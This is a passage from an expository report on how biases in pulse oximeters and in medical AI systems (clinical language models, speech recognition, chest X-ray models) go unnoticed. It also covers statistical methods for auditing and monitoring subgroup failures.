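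The account is also hard to test. Its definition covers only biases that match an existing injustice, so a list of oppressive devices will always show that pattern. Liao and Carbonell also say that both over-diagnosis and under-diagnosis can be forms of oppression, so few results would count against them. A better test would compare how long biases lasted across all biased devices, including those that work worse for white people or men.

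Ordinary neglect by companies and regulators is a simpler explanation, but it fits only some of the cases. Checking subgroups costs money, nobody has a clear duty to do it, and the people who would benefit do not know they need it. This fits the forehead thermometer, which nobody had properly tested by race, and the diabetes test's error in people with sickle cell trait. Neglect cannot explain race correction, which took decades of deliberate work. It also does not easily explain why oximeter labels mentioned nail polish far more often than dark skin. Manufacturers may have preferred to warn about something that a user can remove.

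The two explanations overlap, because Liao and Carbonell also think that individually harmless decisions can add up to serious harm. The explanations differ mainly in the remedies they suggest. If neglect is the cause, larger tests with separate results for each group should solve most of the problem. Liao and Carbonell doubt that technical fixes are enough, citing Chinese scientists who replaced lung function norms based on white people with "Chinese" norms, but measured only the Han majority.

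Some oximeter manufacturers offer a third explanation, that good devices show no clinically important difference, so there was little to find. This fits the large variation between models and the reassuring result of Masimo's small INSPIRE study, but not the results of the experiment on people with weak pulses, which tested devices from two leading brands, Masimo and Nellcor.

A difference can also matter clinically without causing a missed emergency. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a Mass General Brigham study of people whose breathing is interrupted during sleep. Sleep laboratories often count a partial interruption only if the oximeter shows a large enough fall in oxygen. Scoring by oxygen identified about 20% fewer partial interruptions in Black participants than in white participants, which could make Black patients' illness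 look milder.

Melanin can have this effect because the error it causes grows as saturation falls. A constant error would cancel out when the laboratory subtracted one reading from another. In the earlier example, where melanin lowered R by 7%, a true fall of 4.0 points would appear as 3.7 and fail a 4-point criterion. The sleep study's result could also reflect a real difference in how far oxygen fell. A comparison with arterial blood would show whether it did.

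### What has changed the incentives

Roots Community Health Center (2023) announced on 13 November 2023 that it had sued manufacturers and sellers of oximeters in a California court. It asked the court to stop sales of unreliable devices or require warnings to buyers. Oza (2024), in *Fingertip oxygen sensors can fail on dark skin*, calls the suit the first against oximeter manufacturers. By January 2024 the defendants included Medtronic (which sells Nellcor oximeters), Masimo, GE HealthCare, CVS and Walgreens.

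Lawsuits can discourage testing, because plaintiffs could use a company's own study to show that it knew of a problem. But the Roots Community Health Center's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the defendants "were aware or should have been aware" of the Michigan findings by the end of 2020. If courts accept that argument, a company gains little by not testing its own devices.

The suit has led to warnings rather than better oximeters. In October 2024 Roots Community Health announced that Medtronic had agreed to give its hospital customers in California labels and brochures about possible errors on dark skin. Three companies that sell to consumers, Veridian, Gurin and Zewa, had also settled. The companies did not disclose the full terms, according to MedTech Dive, and the case continued against others, including Masimo and GE HealthCare.

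About two dozen state attorneys general also wrote to the FDA in November 2023, urging it to act on the problem. The agency published a discussion paper that month and draft guidance in January 2025, but it had been working on the issue since 2021, so the letter's influence is uncertain. In Britain, the government published its independent review, *Equity in medical devices*, in March 2024. The review panel wanted regulators to require evidence that new oximeters are accurate on darker skin, but it could not make them do so.

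Public test results let hospitals compare devices without relying on the manufacturers, and they give a company with a good device a better chance of winning sales. The Open Oximetry project, based at the University of California, San Francisco, for example, tests oximeters on healthy volunteers with a range of skin tones and publishes results for named models.

Manufacturers have begun to advertise performance across skin tones. On 8 June 2026 Medtronic announced FDA clearance of a Nellcor system with a new processor, Nell-EQ, which adjusts how it interprets the light signal to suit the patient and the sensor. The company acknowledges that skin tone has affected oximeter performance, and claims that its Nellcor devices lead in "equitable patient monitoring". It says that its studies included the full range of skin tones and that it designed the processor to support more consistent readings.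 Neither statement shows how large the remaining difference between skin tones is.

Philips is more specific, reporting an ARMS of 1.6 points for its reusable clip sensor and a difference in accuracy of less than 0.5 points between light and dark skin at saturations of 85 to 100% (Pennic, 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*). If the second figure refers to bias, it is well within the 1.5-point limit in the FDA's draft. In the earlier example of a patient at 91%, a bias of 0.5 points would raise the chance of a missed alarm from 7% to about 11%.

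The figure is less reassuring if it refers to ARMS. Suppose the sensor has no bias on light skin, reads 1.2 points too high on dark skin, and has a random error of 1.5 points on both. Its ARMS is 1.5 on light skin and 1.9 on dark skin, a difference of about 0.4. If a quarter of the readings come from people with dark skin, the pooled ARMS is 1.6. A sensor could therefore match both of the company's figures while having a bias as large as the one EXAKT found in some home oximeters.

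## Can AI systems fail unseen in the same way?

AI systems can fail unseen in the same way, and some already have. The conditions that hid the oximeters' error are common in AI. Developers publish average scores, and they train their systems on data from people who may not resemble the eventual users. A wrong answer often looks as plausible as a right one, and most users have no reference standard to check it against. But many AI systems are much easier to test than an oximeter, because anyone can submit the same case twice with one detail changed.

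### Changing only the patient's background

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write replies from huge amounts of text. Researchers test a model for subgroup failures by describing a patient to it, changing only a phrase about the patient's background, and comparing the answers.

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a large test of this kind, published in *Nature Medicine*. The researchers gave each of 1,000 emergency cases 32 different backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations from nine models. When symptoms were identical, the models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients and were more likely to advise no further tests for low-income patients.

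*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier, smaller version of the study, tested models including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Qwen-2, Gemma-2 and Phi-3.5. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment when the patient was described as homeless than when no background was given. Race had much smaller effects on urgency. Llama 3.1, for instance, gave Black patients an urgency score 2.7% higher. A doctor would normally see a model's answer to only one version of the case, just as a nurse usually sees an oximeter reading without a blood result.

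These tests show that an answer changed, but not which answer was right. Mental illness is more common among homeless people, so a somewhat higher rate of assessment might be defensible. Giving a poor patient fewer scans for the same symptoms is harder to justify. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review, notes that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences.

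Random variation can also look like bias, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If a model changes its decision 15% of the time when researchers repeat the exact same question, a 15% rate of change after they alter the patient's race is no evidence of bias.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 mostly newer models for this variation, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and several versions of Llama and Qwen. They varied the patient's race and sex, either by stating them or by changing the name, and asked the models about pain and opioids. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. On 50 cases written by clinicians, they could rule out a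 difference of more than a quarter of a point on a ten-point pain scale in all but one comparison. They were less certain about opioids, and in some comparisons could not rule out a difference of up to 16 percentage points in how often a model offered one.

The choice of model affected the recommended opioid dose far more than the patient's race or sex did. For the same white male patients, Gemma 3 12B recommended the higher dose in 6% of answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%.

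Newer models may have improved, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed differences by race and gender on the same set of cases. However, the result covers only one task, and it does not cover the most capable systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because the models tested from those companies were small or older ones. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication.

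Race and sex may also be the wrong characteristics to check. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, in which a psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not. A developer who compared only racial groups would have approved those models.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026, has a similar weakness. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* summarises a test of 60 cases, each in 16 versions, in which the system recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) adds that race and gender had no significant effect, but playing down the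 symptoms multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7. For example, that would raise a 10% chance of less urgent advice to about 57%.

A patient at home cannot check this advice any more than they can check a home oximeter. Trying the system out might not help either, since it correctly recognised textbook emergencies such as a stroke.

### Speech recognition and accents

Speech recognition systems turn recordings into text, and the usual measure of their accuracy is the word error rate:

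$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substituted} + \text{inserted} + \text{missing words}}{\text{words spoken}}$$

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial speech recognition systems made roughly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer, publicly available models for the same problem. All nine had error rates of 1.5 to 3.5% on a standard set of clear recordings. But when Americans of different ethnicities read the same sentences aloud, every model had its highest error rate for Black speakers. Like the oximeter's error after 1990, this failure has persisted despite published evidence.

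A ratio between groups' error rates can mislead, just as an average can. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. That is a threefold gap, but its error rate for Black speakers was still the lowest of all nine models. Wav2Vec2, the oldest type of system in the test, had a smaller relative gap because it did badly for everyone, with an error rate of 41.6% for Black speakers.

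A new version of a system can perform worse for one group even when average performance improves. Ginjala and colleagues compared three sizes of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model.

| Whisper model | Error rate, all speakers | Error rate, Indian accents | Inserted words, Indian accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16.6% | 17.6% | 3.2% |
| Medium | 12.6% | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Large-v3 | 11.0% | 19.0% | 9.6% |

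A hospital that replaced the medium model with large-v3 because of its better average would have made transcripts worse for speakers with Indian accents. Many of the extra words were obvious errors, such as a phrase repeated over and over, but others were fluent and made up. For example, large-v3 transcribed a remark about growing sea monkeys as "go and see what happens", and someone who read that without hearing the recording would have no reason to doubt it.

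Tests on clean recordings can hide a speech recognizer's failures, just as tests on healthy volunteers with strong pulses can hide an oximeter's. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence into the recordings, the small Whisper model's error rate for African accents rose to 4.2 times its previous level, while the rate for Canadian accents barely changed. Weak blood flow likewise increased the oximeters' error much more on dark skin than on light skin.

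Broad labels for accents are no more precise than broad labels for race. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) tested commercial and open models on English from several African countries. The error rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe averaged 39% but ranged from 15% to 60% depending on the accent. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) found that the small Whisper model identified American English as English in 98.5% of recordings, but Malaysian English in only 61.4%.

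### Chest X-rays and the shared threshold

In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that AI models for reading chest X-rays were more likely to call a sick patient healthy if the patient was female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. Like a pooled ARMS, a model's overall score did not show the difference. Researchers still use this under-diagnosis gap. For example, it is the main measure of fairness in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026).

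Critics replied that the groups also differed in how common disease was and in how reliably the X-rays were labelled. An X-ray model gives each image a score and reports disease if the score exceeds a threshold. A more recent question is whether the models are worse at recognising disease in some groups or only use an unsuitable threshold for them. The AUROC, another name for the C statistic that researchers used to compare lung equations, does not depend on the threshold.

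Two groups can have the same AUROC but very different error rates. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 1.0, and everyone in group B scores 0.5 points higher than a comparable person in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, healthy patients | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average score, sick patients | 1.84 | 2.34 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
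| Healthy patients reported as sick | 16% | 31% |
| Sick patients missed | 20% | 9% |

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern partly like this in 117 chest X-ray models, each built to detect one finding. The models build on nine existing image-analysis systems, including recent ones such as DINOv3 and RAD-DINO. No model's AUROC differed significantly between racial groups within either of two US hospitals, but the false alarm rate did in 107 models at the first hospital and 54 at the second. The typical gap between the highest and lowest groups was 12 false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays at the first and 6 at the second.

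Sensitivity did not differ significantly between racial groups at either hospital, so the comparison did not confirm a racial gap in missed disease. It also did not prove that the models ranked every group equally well, because at the first hospital an AUROC difference typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, even before correction for the number of models.

Other studies have reported racial gaps that are harder to interpret. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reported a gap of 8.7 points in AUPRC, a measure that depends partly on how common a disease is. Disease rates in the study varied substantially by race, so the gap does not by itself show that the model was worse at recognising disease in some racial groups than in others.

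Hospitals could set a separate threshold for each group without retraining the model. This would take little work, but a threshold that depends on the patient's race is a form of race correction, with the same difficulties as in spirometry. If one group's scores are higher because more of its members have early or unlabelled disease, a separate threshold would hide that disease.

The labels themselves can be wrong. In the data that Lotfinia and colleagues used, a finding missing from the label counted as absent. If radiologists overlook a disease more often in one group, a model that overlooks the same cases will be marked correct.

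### When the target is wrong

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found an error in the quantity predicted by a commercial algorithm, which US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. As a result, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They made up 17.7% of the patients selected for extra help, and would have made up 46.5% without the bias.

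Suppose each unit of illness leads to $1,000 of spending on a white patient and $800 on a Black patient, and extra help starts at a predicted cost of $8,000. A white patient qualifies at 8 units of illness, but a Black patient only at 10. The predictions could be perfect for both groups, so comparing them with actual costs would not reveal this gap. Race-specific lung norms concealed harm in much the same way, because the effects of the harm were built into the standard of comparison. In both cases, researchers needed evidence from outside the test. For the cost predictions, Obermeyer and colleagues used signs of uncontrolled illness.

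The developer of such an algorithm can replace cost with a direct measure of health. Later work suggests that biases in language models are harder to trace. A model that answers questions about any patient has no single column of data, like cost, that an investigator could examine and replace.

### How a model inherits a sensor's error

An AI system can also learn the error of a device that supplies its data. Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, measured this effect with 163,396 pairs of oximeter and blood readings from 34,252 intensive care patients. They trained models to predict death in hospital and worsening organ function. The two versions of each model differed only in whether they used the oximeter reading (SpO2) or the blood result (SaO2).

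The difference appeared among patients whose oximeter had read at least 3 points too high. In this group, the blood-based model identified 63% of the deaths and the oximeter-based model 59%. The oximeter-based model still made more correct predictions overall, because the falsely high readings made it less likely to raise a false alarm. An oximeter that reads too high can have the same misleading advantage when used on its own.

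The loss was modest, probably because the models also used blood pressure, laboratory results and many other measurements. Occult hypoxaemia was more common in Black patients (3.8%) than in white patients (2.8%), but the models' performance did not deteriorate significantly for Black patients as a group. Race is only a rough guide to skin tone, and many readings are not 3 points too high even on dark skin.

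Martins and colleagues could detect the inherited error because they had blood samples and knew which patients had died. If the oximeter reading is itself the target, a test may show nothing. Suppose that the oximeter reads b points too high on dark skin and is unbiased on light skin. A model trained to minimise its average squared error against the oximeter will aim for

$$\text{prediction} = \text{expected SaO2} + b \times p$$

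where p is the probability, given the model's inputs, that the person has dark skin. If b is 1.5 and the inputs are video of the skin, p will be close to 1 for a dark-skinned person, and the model will learn almost the whole error. If the inputs reveal nothing about skin tone and 15% of people in the data have dark skin, the model will read about 0.2 points too high for everyone.

*Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) describes a system that is probably closer to the second case. It estimates oxygen saturation from a person's breathing, detected with radio waves, and its developers treated oximeter readings as the true values. Those readings were higher on average for Black people than for white people, while the system's estimates differed less between the two groups. The developers concluded that the system reduced the oximeter's bias. That is plausible, but confirming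 it would require blood samples.

Judging a model's estimates against oximeter readings would penalise a more accurate model. If a dark-skinned patient has a true saturation of 91% and the oximeter reads 92.5%, a correct estimate of 91% would count as 1.5 points off, while an estimate of 92.5% would count as perfect.

Removing race from the inputs does not solve the problem, because the readings can reveal race. *Bias in vital signs?* describes models that predicted patients' ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. The AUROC was 0.72 with oximeter readings and 0.60 with arterial readings, so the oximeter itself had added information about ethnicity.

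### Where AI differs from a medical device

| | Pulse oximeter | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Record of use | Often lacks the model of device | Software can save each input, answer and version |
| Repeating a test with one change | Needs another volunteer or measurement | Often takes seconds |
| Correcting a fault | May need new hardware | An update can reach every user |
| How long a test result stays relevant | Often years | Possibly until the next update |
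| Use | Estimates one quantity | May answer almost any question |
| Groups to compare | Engineers suspected skin colour from the start | Often unknown |

AI's clearest advantage is that it costs little to test, whereas a desaturation study needs a laboratory and a catheter in each volunteer's artery. Young and Matthews paid commercial providers $14.68 for about 37,000 answers, or 0.04 cents each, and ran most of the other models on their own computer. Outsiders can therefore test a language model without the manufacturer's permission or a hospital's records.

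Altering one detail works best with text, because nobody can change only the race of a real patient in an X-ray. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a method that adds one phrase at a time, such as a need for an interpreter, to a patient's description and leaves the symptoms unchanged. Even with text, different ways of signalling the same group can lead to different conclusions about bias, as they did in an analysis of 14.8 million prompts that Young and Matthews cite.

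Saved outputs are useful only if someone can find out the right answers. A company could store every transcript its speech recognition system produced and still not know how often the system mistranscribed speakers with Indian accents. The hospitals that stored millions of oximeter readings without comparing them with blood results were in the same position.

Quick updates to an AI model can fix a failure or create one. Changing a setting can also make an earlier test irrelevant. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often when Young and Matthews switched on its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. Providers can change a model without telling users, whereas an oximeter that a hospital tested last year is usually still the same device.

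The number of possible groups is a harder problem, because failures can affect combinations of characteristics. Suppose a model makes errors for 10% of white men and Black women, and for 20% of white women and Black men. If the four groups are equally large, the error rate is 15% for each race and each sex, so separate comparisons by race and by sex would show no difference. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined combinations of race and sex in emergency triage. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and most would contain too few people for a reliable comparison.

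Some groups have no label. Hospital records do not identify people who habitually play down their symptoms, although the ChatGPT Health test suggests that these people could get dangerously reassuring advice. Sickle cell trait was also missing from many patients' records.

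## Which methods would find a failing group sooner?

An analyst can find a failing group by simply comparing error rates across groups, provided they know who belongs to each group and what the correct answer was in enough cases. If either piece of information is missing, the analyst has to rely on assumptions, and a wrong assumption can keep the failure hidden.

### Comparing error rates by group

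The analyst first has to choose which error to compare. For a sepsis alarm, *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a stress test of audit methods on simulated patients, prioritizes missed cases because each hour of delay lowers the chance of survival.

A model can miss a disease only in people who have it, and even a huge dataset may include few such people from a given group. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, used 217,672 mammograms to train and test a model. Only 19 of the images that radiologists had rated suspicious or malignant came from American Indian or Alaska Native patients. Across all patients, the model detected 68% of images with these ratings. With 19 images, the detection rate for American Indian or Alaska Native patients would have to be about 30 percentage points lower for a standard statistical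 test to have an 80% chance of finding the difference.

In their simulations, Roy and colleagues found that a gap's statistical significance depended less on its size than on how it compared with the smallest gap the test could detect. A report that shows no gap between groups should therefore state the smallest gap the test could have detected. Including that figure would have made the old oximeter tests, with two dark-skinned volunteers, much less reassuring.

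### Monitoring continuously

A single comparison at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and repeating it every week raises that chance. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test as data arrive is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if nothing is wrong.

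One alternative is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up small excesses over time. To detect a rise in the error rate, the analyst calculates

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + m_i - \mu - k)$$

where $m_i$ is the error rate in month i, μ is the expected rate, and k is an allowance that stops small chance excesses from accumulating. Suppose that staff check 100 cases a month from one group, that the expected error rate is 3%, and that k is 1.5 points. Chance alone gives the monthly rate a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Kundu and colleagues set the alarm at four standard deviations, which here is 6.8 points.

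| Month | Error rate | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7% | +2.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 6% | +1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4% | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 8% | +3.5 | 7.5 (alarm) |

No single month is three standard deviations above 3%, but together they trigger the alarm.

The choice of μ matters most. Kundu and colleagues calculate it from the batches of images used to train the model, so their chart detects changes from past performance. The oximeters' error on dark skin was there from the start, so a chart that took its expected rate from dark-skinned patients' own past readings would probably have raised no alarm for decades. To find such a failure, the analyst has to set μ to the error rate in other groups or to the highest acceptable rate.

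Alarm levels are also hard to set in advance. At its main setting, Roy and colleagues' method missed 8 of 48 simulated shifts and raised 27 false alarms. The false alarms and nearly all the missed shifts came from different simulated populations, so a level that suited one population did not suit another.

E-values offer a stricter guarantee against false alarms. An e-value works like the winnings from a series of bets that the system is failing. The analyst starts with 1 and, after each checked case, multiplies by how much more likely the result would be if the group's error rate were 6% rather than 3%. An error doubles the total, because 0.06/0.03 = 2. A correct answer multiplies it by 0.94/0.97, or about 0.969:

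$$E = 2^{\text{errors}} \times 0.969^{\text{correct answers}}$$

If the true error rate is 3%, the average multiplier is 0.03 × 2 + 0.97 × 0.969 = 1, so the analyst expects to gain nothing. The chance that the total ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the analyst looks. If the true rate is 6%, the total typically reaches 20 after roughly 250 to 300 checked cases.

*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) compares e-values with tests that allow a few planned looks at the data. The planned tests had more power, but e-values had more when researchers monitored continuously. Planned tests may therefore work better for a hospital that reviews results twice a year, and e-values for a company that checks every day.

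### The cost of watching many groups

An analyst who tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when none of them is failing. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20, so that each group must pass a test at the 0.25% level. In the sample-size formula for oximeters, this changes 1.96 to 3.02. The number of cases needed per group grows by a factor of

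$$\frac{(3.02 + 0.84)^2}{(1.96 + 0.84)^2} \approx 1.9$$

Watching 20 groups instead of one therefore nearly doubles the sample needed from each.

Roy and colleagues use a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the groups an analyst flags. It suits screening, where a false alarm leads only to a closer look.

With e-values, the analyst can average the results for all 20 groups. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that the average is also a valid e-value, so no further correction is needed. But if one group is failing and the other 19 add almost nothing, that group's total must reach 400 to bring the average to 20. Because 400 is 20 squared, this takes about twice as many cases as reaching 20 would.

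### When correct answers are expensive

Often nobody knows the correct answer until an expert has spent time on the case. Changes in the incoming data, such as a rise in the share of older patients, take less work to detect than errors. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend testing separately for such changes and for a decline in performance. Testing for data changes can give an early warning, but only the performance test shows that the system is making more errors.

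To measure errors affordably, an organisation can check an audit sample, a set of cases chosen by design. Suppose it can afford to check 200 cases a month. One group makes up 5% of use and has an error rate of 6%, compared with 3% for everyone else. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the number of checked cases needed from the group is

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times [0.06 \times 0.94 + (0.03 \times 0.97)/r]}{0.03^2}$$

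where r is the number of other cases checked for each case from the group.

| | Random audits | Half the audits from the group |
|---|---|---|
| Group's cases checked per month | 10 | 100 |
| Other cases checked per month | 190 | 100 |
| Group's cases needed | About 505 | About 745 |
| Time needed | About 50 months | About 7.5 months |

For the same budget, the second design finds the failure three and a half years sooner. It needs more cases from the group because it checks fewer from everyone else, but it collects them ten times as fast. The analyst must reweight the results before reporting an overall error rate, because the raw rate would be 4.5%, while the true rate across all users is 3.15%.

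This works only if somebody already suspects the group and can identify its members before choosing cases. An organisation that divides its 200 monthly audits equally among 20 groups, each making up 5% of use, is back to 10 cases per group a month. After correcting for testing 20 groups, it would need about eight years to find the failure.

An AI provider may release many new versions in that time. But if the correct answer does not depend on the system, as with the transcript of a recording, the auditor can keep the checked cases and run every new version on them. This test would have revealed the failure of Whisper's large-v3 model on Indian accents on the day of the update.

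Auditors can also save effort by using early results to decide which cases to check next. Zhou and colleagues tried this on a language model system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories of information. An automated auditor that was not given the categories learned to concentrate on the less accurate ones. Ordinary significance tests do not allow for such flexible choices, so Zhou and colleagues used e-values, which do.

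In a separate experiment, researchers built a weakness in chemistry into a simulated AI system. An auditor who knew about the weakness could prove it after 15 to 25 cases. Auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed the system despite the weakness, because they used too many of their checks elsewhere. A pass therefore means little unless the auditor's strategy was good enough to find a failure. An adaptive audit also cannot measure the system's average error rate, because the auditor deliberately picks difficult cases.

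A cheaper option is to have a second AI model judge every output, but the judge may miss the same errors as the first model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes that clinicians also review a random sample, and that analysts use CUSUM to track how often the clinicians disagree with the judge. For example, clinicians might find that more and more AI-written notes lack follow-up instructions while the judge's scores stay the same. An analyst looking for a subgroup failure would have to track the disagreement for each group separately, because a judge that misreads one dialect could still look reliable on average.

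### When decisions hide the truth

An outcome may be known only for people who received a particular decision. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose an AI model flags patients for a confirmatory test. Doctors test everyone it flags and, on their own judgement, some of the others. They test 10% of the sick patients the model misses in group A, but only 2% in group B, whose members find it harder to get a second appointment.

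| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the model and confirmed | 800 | 600 |
| Missed by the model, found by a doctor | 20 | 8 |
| Missed by both | 180 | 392 |
| True detection rate | 80% | 60% |
| Detection rate according to the records | 97.6% | 98.7% |

The records make the model look slightly better for the group it is failing. More data of the same kind would not help.

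The remedy is to test a small random share of the patients whom the model did not flag. If the share is 5%, each sick patient found this way represents 20, so the analyst can estimate the true detection rate. Most of these tests will be on healthy people, though, and random testing may be unethical if the test is risky, as when it requires a needle in an artery.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes an alternative that uses differences between decision-makers. If some doctors test far more patients than others, their results indicate what the others missed. This works best when patients reach doctors roughly at random. It is harder to defend if doctors base decisions on something they saw at the bedside and did not record.

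The paper deals with predictions of neurological recovery, where the problem is especially serious. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect a patient not to recover, the patient's death seems to confirm the prediction. Nobody can observe what would have happened with continued life support, so the researchers asked experts to judge it, but those experts may share the assumptions of the doctors who made the decision.

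Treatment can also make a correct warning look wrong. Suppose an alarm sounds for 100 patients in each of two groups, all of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Prompt treatment prevents deterioration in 60 patients in the first group, but slower treatment prevents it in only 30 in the second. In the records, the alarm then appears to have been right for 40% of the first group and 70% of the second, so it seems to work better for the patients who got worse care. Retraining the model on these records would train it to raise fewer alarms for patients like those in the first group.

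Hospitals can reduce this problem by first running a model without showing staff its predictions. Even then, staff will treat some patients on their own judgement.

### When the recorded answers are wrong

Errors in the recorded answers, or labels, can affect both a model and the test of it. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) describes an experiment that introduced label errors for one group of images at a time in models that classify breast density from mammograms. When the errors affected the most common make of scanner, the detection rate for that make fell only slightly if clean labels were used to set the model's threshold. It fell to 52% if biased labels were used, and the rates for two other makes fell by about 10 percentage points.

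A small set of carefully checked answers can therefore be worth paying for, even if a huge set of routine ones is free. But someone first has to suspect that the routine answers are wrong. One way to find grounds for suspicion is to compare them with an independent signal, which is another measurement of the same thing that is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

A November 2026 study by Mass General Brigham of sleep apnoea, or interrupted breathing during sleep, counted a partial interruption of airflow only if oxygen also fell by at least 4 points. Medicare and many commercial insurers accept only this rule, according to *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis*.

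Healthcare in Europe reports that the shortfall in Black participants was 21% in one of the study's two groups of volunteers and 20% in the other. The researchers also scored severity by how heart rate responded to each event, and found no comparable racial difference. Skin pigment does not change how fast the heart beats, so the comparison points to a problem with scoring by oxygen rather than to milder disease in Black participants.

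The study added a second group of participants and the heart-rate comparison to earlier work by the same lead researcher, Ali Azarbarzin. Healio (2023) reported that the earlier work found a difference in oxygen readings among 1,955 participants in one of the two groups. Azarbarzin said then that both physiology and the device's accuracy needed more research, according to MDedge.

In both groups, the heart-rate measure also predicted which Black participants would have cardiovascular events or die. The oxygen-based measures showed no significant link to these outcomes. This makes it less likely that the heart-rate measure was the faulty one, though the lack of a significant link is weak evidence that a measure does not work.

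Other studies have mixed results. In *Disparities in objective sleep measures among individuals who have undergone polysomnographic studies*, Black patients' average oxygen readings were 1.6 points higher than white patients' after adjustment, as expected if oximeters read too high on dark skin. But the groups did not differ meaningfully in total breathing events per hour. *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* found no effect of race when researchers switched between the 4-point rule and a more lenient 3-point one.

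A cross-check fails if both signals share the same error, as the two types of infrared thermometer in the Australian study might have. It can also mislead if the second signal is less accurate for some groups. For example, some heart drugs blunt the heart's response, so a group that takes them more often could seem to have milder sleep apnoea.

### Searching for a group that nobody has named

All of these methods start from a known group. Slice discovery instead searches for clusters of similar cases in which a model makes many errors. A typical method converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. An algorithm then clusters the images using their embeddings, the model's predictions and usually the correct answers. A person looks at the clusters with the most errors and tries to work out what the images in each one have in common.

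Researchers test such methods by training a model with a known weakness and checking whether each method finds it. The score is often the share of the ten cases best fitting a discovered cluster that belong to the failing group. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, compared several methods on four sets of images. Domino, a widely used method, scored between 0.41 and 0.86, and simple clustering never scored above 0.21. Their own method scored between 0.78 and 1.0.

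The new method scored better, but it works only with models that first predict concepts people can understand, such as "dark skin", and then use these to reach an answer. Somebody has to supply the concepts in advance, and a developer who had never thought of skin colour might leave it out.

Results on medical images are less impressive. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) built three kinds of weakness into models that read chest X-rays. The first model learned a false link between a disease and the presence of tubes or other devices. The second was trained on too few side views, and the third on wrong labels.

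| Information used for clustering | False link | Rare view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Technical record only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Image and technical record | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
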